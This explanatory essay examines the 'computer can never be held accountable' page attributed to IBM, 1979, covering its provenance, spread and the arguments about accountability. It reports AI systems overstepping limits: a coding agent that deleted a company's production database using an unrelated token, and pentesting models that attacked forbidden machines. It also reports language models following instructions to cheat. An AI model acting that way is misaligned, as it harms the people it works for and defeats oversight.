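# "A computer can never be held accountable": the page attributed to IBM, 1979

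## What the page says, and what it meant in 1979

"A computer can never be held accountable" is the first sentence on a page attributed to a 1979 internal training course at IBM. The second is "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision." A photograph of the page appeared online in 2017. A flood reportedly destroyed the original, and IBM's archive could not find a copy. People now widely quote the two sentences in arguments over what artificial intelligence should be allowed to decide.

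The page is a hole-punched sheet with a few lines of text in capitals. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reproduced a photograph of it on a weblog and described the sheet as coming from "an internal IBM training in 1979". Both the company and the year are based on the account of the person who posted the photograph.

The page is sometimes misquoted. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), a blog post that takes the page as proof that IBM understood the stakes, replaces "accountable" with "responsible". The slip matters because the two terms mean different things elsewhere on the IBM page.

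### The text behind the sentence

Faint lettering shows through the paper. The image description in another blog post, also titled *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), calls it "mirrored ghost text", which is consistent with print on the back of the sheet. Readers on internet forums have transcribed what they could.

A passage headed "The computer mandate" has three entries. The computer's authority is "whatever authority is granted it by the social environment within which it operates". Its responsibility is "to perform as pre-directed by the programmer whenever instructed to do so". Its accountability is "none whatsoever".

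Authority, responsibility and accountability overlap in everyday speech, but here they have different meanings. Authority is the power, granted by others, to decide or act. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. Accountability means having to answer to someone for a decision and bear the consequences. A payroll program has authority as long as the firm pays out whatever it prints, and it is responsible for computing wages as its programmer specified. But it can't be held accountable, because if it underpays a clerk, nobody can reprimand it, demote it or take it to court.

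Another passage is about mandates in general, and its transcription is partly guesswork. According to the passage, a mandate with too little authority fails to provide the tools for using its "leverage". One with too little responsibility has too little leverage for the risks involved, though the readers supplied "has" and "involved" and put a question mark after "involved". The line about accountability is the most important and the worst preserved. Its legible words are "a mandate with too" and "form of suicide". The readers filled the gap with "little accountability is a", presumably based on the lines about authority and responsibility.

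The page then lists "some travesties": company as ogre, company as idiot, company as crook, salesman as laundryman, customer as employee, computer as manager, computer as god. Each entry gives somebody or something a role that belongs to another. Most concern the company, its salesmen and its customers, which suggests the course was for staff who dealt with customers.

Together, these fragments make it likely that the famous sentence belonged to a lesson on how authority, responsibility and accountability should match. On this reading, a manager needs all three in proportion. A computer can have as much authority as people give it, but it has only narrow responsibility and no accountability, so a computer acting as a manager is a travesty. This is an inference, because the photographs show too little of the course to confirm it, and the word "accountability" in the line about suicide is a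 reconstruction. It does explain the "therefore", which looks abrupt when the sentence stands alone.

The rule is for the people who hand out authority, and the printed reason for it is accountability. It applies even to a program that always chooses well, which would still have no accountability. Some forum readers instead take the sentence as a warning that a machine will follow a narrow instruction and ruin everything else. The entry on responsibility lends that reading a little support, since a machine that only performs "as pre-directed" has nothing to fall back on when something unforeseen happens.

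### What counted as a management decision

The IBM page does not define "management decision", but managers and computer specialists of the 1970s had a vocabulary for classifying decisions. Much of it came from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI research. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes the definitions from Simon's book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Decisions are "programmed" to the extent that they are repetitive and routine and somebody has worked out a definite procedure for them. They are "nonprogrammed" to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon regarded these as two ends of a continuum.

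Reordering stock is the standard example of a programmed decision. Suppose a warehouse ships 20 units a day and the supplier takes ten days to deliver. A program can track the count and, when it falls to 200, calculate the order size from a formula and place the order. Gorry and Morton use inventory control to illustrate what they call a fully structured problem, one in which rules cover every phase of the decision: finding the problem, designing possible solutions and choosing among them. The example depends on demand, delivery times and costs being steady enough to be known fairly accurately.

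Closing a plant is near the other end. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (Mowshowitz, 1977) discusses a company that may consolidate its scattered factories into one central facility. The company will count the costs of building the new plant, distribution, packaging and control. It will probably leave out the extra energy for transport, the waste, and the vulnerability of a society that depends on a few large sites. People outside the company bear those burdens. No formula settles how much weight they deserve, and somebody may well demand to know who decided.

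Gorry and Morton also reserve the word "management", in its strict sense, for work above the operational level. They use a classification from Robert Anthony, a Harvard writer on business planning, who divided managerial activity into strategic planning (setting an organisation's objectives and policies), management control (making sure the organisation uses its resources well) and operational control (making sure specific tasks get done). Management control mostly concerns people, while operational control concerns tasks such as manufacturing a particular part.

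In that vocabulary the stock program makes no management decisions, so the rule on the IBM page doesn't apply to it. The rule more plausibly covers choices about an organisation's people, money or aims that no settled procedure covers. If it covered everything a manager used to decide, it would also rule out computerised inventory control, which Mowshowitz could describe as commonplace by 1977. IBM is unlikely to have trained its staff to reject so much of what customers did with its machines. People were arguing at the time about where the line fell between these choices and routine ones.

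### The argument over computers and managers

Simon expected the line to move a long way. Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) describes Simon as given to "the most strident predictions" of rapid success for artificial intelligence. In 1960 the editors of a volume asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation, and Simon's answer, which looked ahead to 1985, was more measured. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever is relatively better at it, and expected people to keep their largest advantage in flexible, general-purpose problem solving and in using their senses, hands and legs. Change inside companies was also gradual. Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* records a growing amount of decision-making with computers, but also that middle managers "have not been swept away".

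For Simon, the division of work between people and computers depended on what each did well, and it could change. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly argued that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility than on "the economic and other consequences of the change". The "never" on the IBM page is different because it sets no condition that a better or cheaper machine could meet.

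These ideas were still current in the late 1970s. The bibliography *Herbert Alexander Simon* lists a revised edition of *The New Science of Management Decision* in 1977. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg reviewed the book that June, and a note on the *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977) dates his doubts about Simon's view of intuition to that time.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, raised a deeper objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to a Social Science Research Council summary of the same title, the book separates deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that could eventually be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotion and other things that can't be reduced to calculation. The book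 argues that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, so people should never let them make important decisions. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, told medical readers that the book was about "tasks that ought to be done only by humans". The discussion was still going in 1979, the year claimed for the IBM page, when Angus reviewed the book in *Wisdom and Machines*.

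Weizenbaum reaches a conclusion close to the IBM page's, but from a different premise. A wise machine that nobody could punish would weaken Weizenbaum's argument but not the page's.

The argument from accountability appears more clearly in Weizenbaum's 1972 article in *Science*. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, quotes the article's claim that responsibility "has altogether evaporated", since no human answers for "what the machine says" and people therefore have no basis for challenging it. (Weizenbaum's "responsibility" is what the IBM page calls accountability.) Rosenberg's work is an MIT master's thesis from January 1980, supervised by Weizenbaum and funded partly by an IBM research contract. Rosenberg reports that some people were already proposing to make the computer responsible for its share of the decisions, and finds it "far from clear" what that could mean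 to the people affected. The thesis also describes users who treat systems they cannot understand as authorities beyond challenge, which is close to the "computer mandate", where a computer has whatever authority its surroundings grant it. IBM's funding does not make these views IBM's, but the thesis shows that a researcher it helped fund was asking the same question as the page, in almost the same terms, within weeks of the end of 1979.

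Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, focused more on the organisation around the computer than on the computer itself. The 1977 report, first given as a public lecture, describes companies breaking management work into tasks small enough to program, much as factories had once broken up the work of craftsmen. Middle managers gradually lose autonomy and keep only a "technical responsibility" for a defined step, which may also end up inside a program. Mowshowitz argues that moral responsibility does not spread out in the same way, so large organisations end up with concentrated power while "responsibility is everywhere and nowhere".

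This comes closer than any other writing of the period to the IBM page's split between responsibility and accountability. A program can take over the duty to perform a step, but people remain answerable for it. Mowshowitz would probably have found the IBM rule too reassuring, though. If hierarchy and the drive for efficiency dissolve responsibility, barring computers from management decisions does not restore it. Managers who follow a system's categories and see only the data it admits have already lost much of their judgment.

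By 1980 the worry had reached consumer banking. Kling and Lundegaard (1980) took the title *Passing the digital buck* from "passing the buck", the idiom for shifting responsibility onto someone else. Rob Kling had used the same phrase in 1976 for a paper on electronic funds transfer, the computer systems that move money between accounts. Its abstract (reprinted by a former colleague in *Value Tradeoffs for a Cashless Society*, 2021) weighs the financial benefits for the institutions running these systems against unresolved social, legal and technical questions for the public. One of the 1980 article's two authors chaired a working group on the "Social Accountability of Computing" at the International Federation for Information Processing, which is made up of computing societies. Computing professionals were therefore already using the word "accountability" about their own field, although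 they applied it to computing as a practice rather than to the individual machine.

### IBM's own line

IBM told its managers a good deal about responsibility. *Thirty Years of Management Briefings* (1988) collects letters from the company's chief executives to all managers, and the early ones, by Thomas J. Watson Jr., often teach through a case. In one from November 1958, an IBM agent had promised a neighbour in writing that a new office building would stay below the neighbour's second-storey windows. The project coordinator never saw the letter, the plans changed, and the wall went up a storey higher. IBM paid the neighbour a large sum. Watson concluded that each person must acknowledge "personal responsibility for what we say and do". A briefing from October 1959 discussed delegation, citing a survey in which 47 percent of the IBM managers complained that their superiors failed to delegate,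 a larger share than named any other obstacle to doing their jobs.

The IBM page does resemble the "mandate" lesson, but only loosely. Watson was writing about people, two decades before the date claimed for the page, and his cases concern how one employee should hand work to another or answer for a promise. A trainer who wanted to extend that teaching to computers could have drawn on this material.

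IBM's advertising came closer to the subject with a slogan of the late 1960s, "Machines should work. People should think." In *Motto Origin*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, mr_peter_morris (2025) traces the advertisement to what appear to be 1967 issues of *Business Week*, *Forbes*, *Newsweek* and other magazines, and finds the line in the minutes of a February 1968 meeting. Today in Science History's *IBM Quotes* cites it from a 1969 book on computers. The slogan built on IBM's much older motto, "Think", which also left the thinking to people and which IBM's *The origins of THINK* connects with machines "built to hasten decision-making".

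That is the same division of labour as on the IBM page, but for a different reason. The slogan was a promise to customers that machines would free them from drudgery, and had nothing to do with who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. An IBM employee in 1979 could have reached the rule by combining the company's habit of reserving thought for people with the argument that Weizenbaum and others were making about responsibility.

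The idea therefore fits 1979 well, a year after France passed a law that touched on automated decisions. But it would fit 1972 or 1985 about as well, and a later writer who knew this literature could have written the same two sentences, so the fit does not show that the page is authentic.

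## How the image surfaced and spread, and what can be verified

The earliest known copy of the image is a post of 17 February 2017 by the Twitter account @bumblebike, though an older one may exist. The account said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* had traced the image to that post by August 2023. Willison, a software developer, later reached the same conclusion, which he qualified with "I believe".

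### From the first post to the archive

In December 2021 @bumblebike reported that the original had been "destroyed by flood in 2019 with most of my things". The poster had asked about it the week before at a video meeting of a "retirees club", presumably one for former IBM staff, and found "almost no one the right age left". If the account of the flood is right, the paper survived for about two years after the photograph went online, but there is no sign that anyone examined it or photographed the rest of the course material in that time.

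In June 2024, Willison asked on Twitter whether anyone knew more about the source. Jonty Wareing, who had already looked into it, replied that someone had found the page while "going through their father's work documents" and that a flood had later destroyed it. Wareing had also corresponded for some time with IBM's corporate archive, which could not locate a copy. Werdmuller's *A computer can never be held accountable*, a blog post from 5 June 2024, preserves Wareing's reply.

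Max Campbell, of the archive's reference desk in Poughkeepsie, New York, had "searched the collection several times for this presentation". He promised Wareing he would look again that day but did not expect to find much, because there was "so little information to go on". Wareing added that branch offices apparently often produced things that nobody archived. On 3 February 2025 Willison published the tweets, Wareing's account and the text of Campbell's letter in one post, which is still the best place to check the page's history.

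### One photograph and one witness

The photograph shows the wording and that somebody had a hole-punched sheet carrying it by February 2017, but it doesn't show how old the sheet was. None of the text that readers have made out on either side names IBM or gives a year.

A casual hoax looks unlikely. Someone who only wanted a striking quotation had no reason to write a second page that readers could make out only in reverse, through the paper. The timing is also slight evidence against a hoax, because the image appeared more than five years before the release of ChatGPT made arguments about machine decisions common. But a genuine training sheet from another computer company, or from IBM in 1985, would look much the same in a photograph.

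The company, the year, the training course and the flood all rest on the word of one account, @bumblebike. Wareing's version is probably not independent evidence, because its flood appears to be the one @bumblebike had described. The poster's testimony is believable, since somebody who had invented the page would have had little reason to ask about it at a retirees' club, but nobody has corroborated any of it, including the visit to the club.

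Retellings disagree about whose page it was. Wareing places it among a father's papers, while some forum readers describe the poster as a former IBM employee. Werdmuller wrote that the original source had "confirmed this a few years ago", but the December 2021 post, as Willison quotes it, supports only the flood and doesn't mention a father. Both versions could be true, since the poster could have worked at the same company as a parent. The difference matters mainly for the date. An employee who took the course would know the year first-hand, whereas someone who found the page in a parent's files would have had to infer it from a cover, a neighbouring document or a family memory.

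*Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* offers a different kind of support. The blogger is "sure I heard the principle in my days in computer science", but this is a memory of the idea, which a student could have picked up from Weizenbaum without seeing the page.

How much the failed search should count against the page depends on how much of this kind of material IBM kept. If the archive holds one in ten of the handouts that branch offices produced in the 1970s, a search for a genuine handout would fail nine times in ten, and a search for an invented one would always fail. Someone who thought the page 50 percent likely to be genuine should then lower that estimate only to about 47 percent. If the archive holds nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9 percent. Wareing's remark about branch offices suggests the first case, though it is second-hand and qualified with "apparently".

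Campbell also had no course title, author or office to search by, and was looking for a "presentation". Such a search could easily miss a sheet filed in a binder under the name of a sales course. Campbell did not write that IBM had never produced the page, so the letter leaves it unconfirmed but does little to discredit it.

A second copy from an unrelated owner would do much to settle the matter, especially if it had a date or an IBM publication number. So would the rest of the binder, if any of it survived the flood or the poster photographed more of it. A course name would give the archive something to look up and former trainees something to recognise. Even a quotation of the sentence in a newsletter or book from before 2017 would help, by showing that the words were in circulation before the photograph.

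### Where the image went

The image spread mostly through people who had no particular interest in its origin. A tweet from CSAIL, the computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped it spread early on. In April 2023 the philosopher Trystan Goetze opened *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, with the page's two sentences and gave that tweet as their source. Goetze used them to introduce a discussion of automated loan decisions, hiring software and autonomous weapons. That August, *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* applied them to online shops and platforms, at a time when authors were finding chatbot-written books on sale under their own names.

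Further images appeared on Mastodon, a decentralised social network. Willison published the evidence in February 2025, and his post reached Hacker News, a discussion site where programmers vote items up. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have seen the image, but this post apparently drew at least 100 points or 100 comments on Hacker News. A user called renzume shared it on Nostr, another decentralised network, from feeds that pick up items above those thresholds.

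By then people were quoting the page in arguments about particular products. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, discussed it alongside an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while the driver was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but Bonderud pointed out that one could also make a case against Tesla, the safety regulator or the people who wrote the software. People used the quotation often enough in disputes over chatbots' harmful advice that the blogger Andy Masley wrote a rebuttal, *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*.

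*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of the use of language models in penetration testing, also quotes the IBM line. Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find the weak points. In one earlier experiment, some models attacked machines that the researchers had explicitly told them to leave alone. Happe and Cito ask who would be liable if an automated test ran a destructive command and disrupted a company or a power plant.

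The page was still circulating in 2026. Wilson (2026) posted it in *History reminds us* on 2 May on Ministry of Testing, a site for software testers, where a reader commented that it "feels very relevant".

Nearly everyone remarks on the page's relevance, which owes a lot to its date. *The 1979 IBM Presentation*, an undated blog post, calls the sentence a "prophetic caution" from the age of mainframes. Without the year and the IBM name, it would be an opinion about computers that anybody might hold, rather than an early warning from a company that sold them. Both details make the page worth sharing, but they rest on a single account, and people who share the page have little reason to look at them closely.

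### How the attribution hardened

Goetze's essay omits the doubt about the page's origin. It states as fact that "In 1979, an IBM presentation included a slide", but the claim can be traced back only to a laboratory's tweet. Happe attributes the line to "a 1970's IBM manual", citing a reference that leads to a blog post from December 2022. A reader who doesn't follow the reference will reasonably assume that somebody has seen the manual.

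Bonderud's article on IBM's own website, dated 31 January 2025, opens with the quotation above the credit "IBM Training Manual, 1979". It gives no title, link or copy for the manual. Wareing had reported by June 2024, at least seven months earlier, that IBM's archive could not find the page. Willison made Campbell's letter public three days after the date on the article.

Bonderud most likely took the line from the internet. The article is a general piece about business and AI, with the quotation as its epigraph. Bonderud does not treat the sentence as company policy, answering "Maybe" to whether businesses should use AI for management decisions and "Almost certainly" to whether they will. Anyone who wants to prove that the page is authentic can now point to IBM's website, but the proof would be circular if IBM got the line from the photograph. A participant in one forum thread about the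 page's origin has already mentioned the article, though for its discussion of AI rather than as proof.

Willison's post also came to sound more certain as other people summarised it. Willison gives the attribution in the opening lines and mentions the flood and the failed search further down, where a hurried reader may miss them. Less than two weeks later, another blogger reposted the image under the same title, *A computer can never be held accountable*, and wrote that Willison had "tracked it down to a training manual from 1979", though Willison had found no manual. The summary that renzume shared does mention the flood, but says the archive could not locate "another copy", as if there were no doubt about the first.

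Retellings also differ on what kind of document the page was. Some call it a slide, a presentation or a manual, and Williamson (2025), in *Machines Know But Don't Care*, calls it both a manual and a "memo" within a few lines. The punched holes suggest a binder more than a projector, but a trainer could have shown the same text on a screen and handed it out on paper, so the photograph doesn't settle the question. *Don't let machines make decisions* attributes the page to "a manager working at IBM", but nobody has identified who wrote it or what job that person held.

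### Misquotations and parodies

Many people seem to quote the page from memory. Happe leaves out "held", writing that a computer "can never be accountable", which shifts the point from what people can do to a machine to the machine's own character. Williamson puts quotation marks around a complete rewrite, "No computer should ever be given the power of making a management decision", and moves the reason to the end. In forum comments, the management decision becomes a "business decision", or an "administrative or executive decision" that a computer may not make because it "cannot be held liable".

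Some of these changes alter the rule. "Business decision" is much broader than "management decision" and could include routine stock orders, which the original wording probably left to machines. Changing "accountable" to "liable" turns a general duty to answer for a decision into a legal question about who pays. A member of the public wrote in a comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that computers cannot be held accountable and so "must not make decisions unsupervised". The commenter may not have had the IBM page in mind, but this version is far milder because it allows a computer to make any decision under supervision.

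Other writers deliberately replace the second sentence while keeping the first. *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability* uses "therefore all computer decisions are management decisions" instead. The post assumes that computers already make decisions, and shifts the argument from whether they should to which people must answer for the results.

In *Scapegoat in the loop*, Greathead (2026), a software developer, completes the statement with "Therefore we must find a human to blame." The line refers to the "human in the loop", the person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Greathead argues that if a linter, a conventional program that tidies up code, introduces a bug, the team blames the linter and files a report. If an AI model introduces one, the team blames the developer who submitted the code, because these models are known to make mistakes and the developer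 should have checked. Greathead sees the same arrangement in self-driving cars that require a driver to stay alert, where the company sells the automation and the driver takes the blame when it fails.

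## Whether the conclusion follows from the premise

The "therefore" on the IBM page depends on a step that the page leaves out. In full, the argument would be:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

This version is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The second line is the missing step, which the page's lesson on matching authority with accountability would have supplied. But it is just as natural to supply a weaker step, that *somebody* must be accountable for every management decision. The conclusion does not follow from that, because a person could be accountable for a decision that a computer made. Greathead's parody, in which "we must find a human to blame", starts from the weaker step.

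### What "held accountable" could mean

Holding people accountable sometimes means asking them to explain themselves. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on a book by the economist Dan Davies, takes this sense from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who treats an account as something one tells about how a thing happened and why the decision looked good at the time. Computers can do some of this, so on this reading the premise is too strong. A stock-control program can print the count that triggered an order and the formula that set its size. A language model can explain anything it has done, although the explanation may be plausible but have little connection to the computation behind the act.

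The premise is much easier to defend if accountability means suffering a penalty, because a computer has no salary, career or liberty to lose. But "never" is still a prediction about every future machine, and it would be false if one of them had interests that a penalty could harm.

If accountability means being corrected, the premise is false. Engineers retrain, restrict and replace programs all the time.

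The argument also needs "accountable" to mean the same thing in both of its first two lines. If it means subject to penalties in the first, then the second has to claim that whoever makes a management decision should stand to lose something by it. That view is reasonable, but it is narrower and easier to dispute than the view that decision-makers should be open to correction.

### The case for the rule

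The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996, long before the photograph appeared, that accountability was eroding as institutions handed important functions to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her essay and list the four barriers to accountability she identified: "many hands", "bugs", "computer as scapegoat" and "ownership without liability".

All four could arise in a single case. Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a family's payments. Designers, testers, data-entry staff and office managers all contributed, so it is hard to blame any one of them (many hands). The developer says that all software has errors (bugs). The clerk blames the computer (scapegoat). The company that owns the program collects the licence fee but disclaims liability for the damage (ownership without liability).

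Of the barriers to accountability in Nissenbaum's essay, only the scapegoat barrier depends on treating the computer as the one who decided. The others would remain even if a clerk signed every letter, so the essay supports the worry behind the IBM page better than it supports the page's remedy.

People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, on the assumption that they control it. An operator answers for the result if the machine behaves as its manual describes, but not if its brakes fail without warning. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can predict, even in principle, what a learning machine will do, so nobody has the control that would make blame fair. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no person is responsible.

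The IBM rule amounts to giving up the machines, at least for management decisions. Matthias dismissed that option as unrealistic. By 2023, according to The Irish Times, he thought closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

The responsibility gap may be smaller than Matthias suggested. A firm that cannot predict what its software will do can still know this, and can answer for choosing to use the software anyway. The firm can also owe a victim an explanation and compensation when no individual deserves blame.

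Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) is about organisations more than machines. Davies uses "accountability sink" to mean an arrangement that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody answers for it. In the example from A Working Library, a hotel company executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest later arrives to find the room unready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to reach the executive. For Davies the essential feature is this broken link, which stops the complaint from affecting how the system runs.

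Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Under this law, the clerk who hears the complaint is not accountable. A computer in the clerk's place could be a very effective sink. But the hotel did not need a computer, and A Working Library describes AI as an expansion of something organisations already did well. Keeping computers out of management would therefore remove one kind of sink and leave the rest.

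### Whether people behave worse through machines

These arguments suggest that delegating to a machine makes bad conduct easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls and earned the reported number in cents for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

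| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Program, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Program, with chosen examples | about 50% |
| Program, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. The dial probably exaggerates the drop, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

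The pattern matters for management because managers often delegate as participants did with the dial, by setting a target and leaving the method open. A participant who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would when writing a rule like "if the die shows 1, report 6".

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die game, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But human agents followed only roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully across the die game and a second game about declaring income for tax, even though refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. Adding an explicit prohibition to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models'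 compliance the most. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all far behind those of late 2026, so the rates may be different now.

The results support involving humans in decisions, but for a different reason than the IBM page gives. Many of the human agents refused to cheat even though nobody had threatened to punish them for it. Conscience seems a more likely explanation than accountability.

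Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, either. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that it made people more prosocial in a game where a group must pay enough into a common fund or risk losing what its members kept. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues, in which people who could choose a human agent to share money for them tended to pick the one who would give away the least. Some of the bad behavior seen when people delegate to machines may therefore come from delegating at all, whether to a machine or a person.

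### Masley's objection and the reply to it

Masley rejects the page's sentiment as "basically incorrect". Masley accepts that nobody can socially punish a computer, but argues that punishment is only a means to better behaviour or less harm, and a clumsy one, since many people behave terribly even after being punished. Companies can do far more to a computer, such as record what it does, look inside it after a mistake, rewrite it, and replace every copy. Masley compares this to performing neurosurgery on a colleague who keeps giving wrong answers, which would work better than a reprimand but would be "deeply evil and totalitarian". Such treatment is routine for computers, so in Masley's view people already hold them to a higher standard than they hold each other.

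Masley's main example is Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose car ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance. The figure is a guess, hedged with "seems" and "probably", but the argument doesn't depend much on its size. A human driver can speed away before anyone reads the number plate, but a Waymo car carries cameras and the company's name, and bad publicity costs the company money. Masley makes a similar point about people who develop delusions while using chatbots. Anonymous posters have long drawn others into delusions online without facing consequences, whereas OpenAI is condemned for each new case involving ChatGPT.

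The weakness is that outsiders depend on the company's willingness to correct its program. That works tolerably well in the case of the cat, because people can see that something went wrong and Waymo wants safe cars. Unfair rejections by a hiring program are harder to detect, because the applicants don't know about each other. If the company announces a repair, they cannot check it. A health insurer may even profit from not fixing a program that wrongly denies claims. If the insurer asked a doctor to deny those claims, the doctor might refuse for fear of losing a medical licence, and could later testify about the request.

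Masley's own example also shifts accountability from the computer to its owner. Waymo takes the bad publicity and changes the software. This is good evidence against a ban on decisions by computers, but the page's first sentence is still true if being held accountable means being penalized.

Davies (2025) also addresses the slogan directly in *Beyond Accountability?*, which opens with the page's two sentences. Davies calls them "hard to definitively track down", says they seem to sum up many people's anxieties about AI in general management, and then asks, "But is it really true?" The law of accountability from the earlier book suggests that one way to approach the question is to look for the person who can change what the computer decides.

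### If the deployer answers for the computer

The main alternative to the IBM rule is to let a computer make decisions as long as its deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to use, answers for the result. How well this works depends on the details, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a retailer's software recommends 300 dismissals and a manager approves them all in an eight-hour day. That leaves an average of 96 seconds for each, without a break. Suppose 15 of the recommendations are mistakes, perhaps because the software counted sick leave as poor attendance. To catch such a mistake, the manager would have to open the file and perhaps call a supervisor. At half an hour per case, reviewing all 300 would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

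A person has formally made every decision, so the retailer has kept to the IBM rule. Under Davies's law, though, the manager is barely accountable, because 96 seconds is too short to change much. The manager will probably take the blame anyway. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person in it absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An article on AIhub adds that people in this position also prevent many failures, and that the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If the manager catches 10 of the 15 mistakes, the retailer sees five bad dismissals in 300 and may think its software is 98 percent accurate when it is actually 95 percent accurate.

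If the software sends the letters by itself, all 15 mistakes go out. The retailer can no longer point to a manager's signature, which is a small gain. But unless the retailer has put somebody in charge, a dismissed worker will reach a helpline whose staff cannot reverse anything.

The retailer could instead let the software decide and hold a named executive accountable for the whole system. The executive would approve the criteria, have the power to halt the dismissals and reinstate people, and risk losing a bonus or a job for ignoring warnings. Staff could spend half an hour on each of 30 randomly chosen cases, 15 hours in total. The sample would still have about a one in five chance of containing none of the 15 mistakes, and checking it would not help workers whose cases were not chosen. Workers would also need a way to make a person reopen their case.

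This last arrangement seems to break the IBM rule, yet someone is far more accountable for the dismissals than in the version with 96-second approvals. A defender of the rule could reply that the executive makes the real management decision by setting the criteria, while a manager who approves whatever appears on the screen decides nothing. This defense works only if the rule depends on who has effective control rather than on who or what produces each decision.

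*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes something similar for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, would have a named person as its owner. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that names the decision's owner.

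The proposal addresses the crumple zone by requiring the named person to be senior, and by having reviewers judge whether that person ignored warnings, whatever the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recognise that a record by itself only obliges someone to explain. Unless the explanation can lead to correction, compensation or a sanction, they write, "the name is decoration". The retailer's manager, whose name is on 300 approvals, is a fair example.

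### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletions at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars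 and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. It accounted for itself more promptly and frankly than many managers do, but this restored no data, and the agent lost nothing by it.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's responsibility for a later post. When someone objected that Crane was blaming everyone except PocketOS, Crane replied, "We owned our mistake", PC Gamer reports. The mistake was keeping a key to the live system on a company computer. Crane also compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver had paid for but never got. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, since at least four organisations were involved if one counts Anthropic.

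The most useful correction was to Railway's system, not the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway recovered the data and changed its interface so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Its dashboard already had that delay, but the route the agent used did not. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a named owner for an agent's access. That person might have asked beforehand what the token could do, although Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much it allowed.

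Crane's post does not mention the IBM page, and the page's rule fits the case awkwardly because nobody had asked the agent for a management decision. The agent was doing operational work, with more authority than anyone had meant to give it.

### The dispute over superintelligent AI

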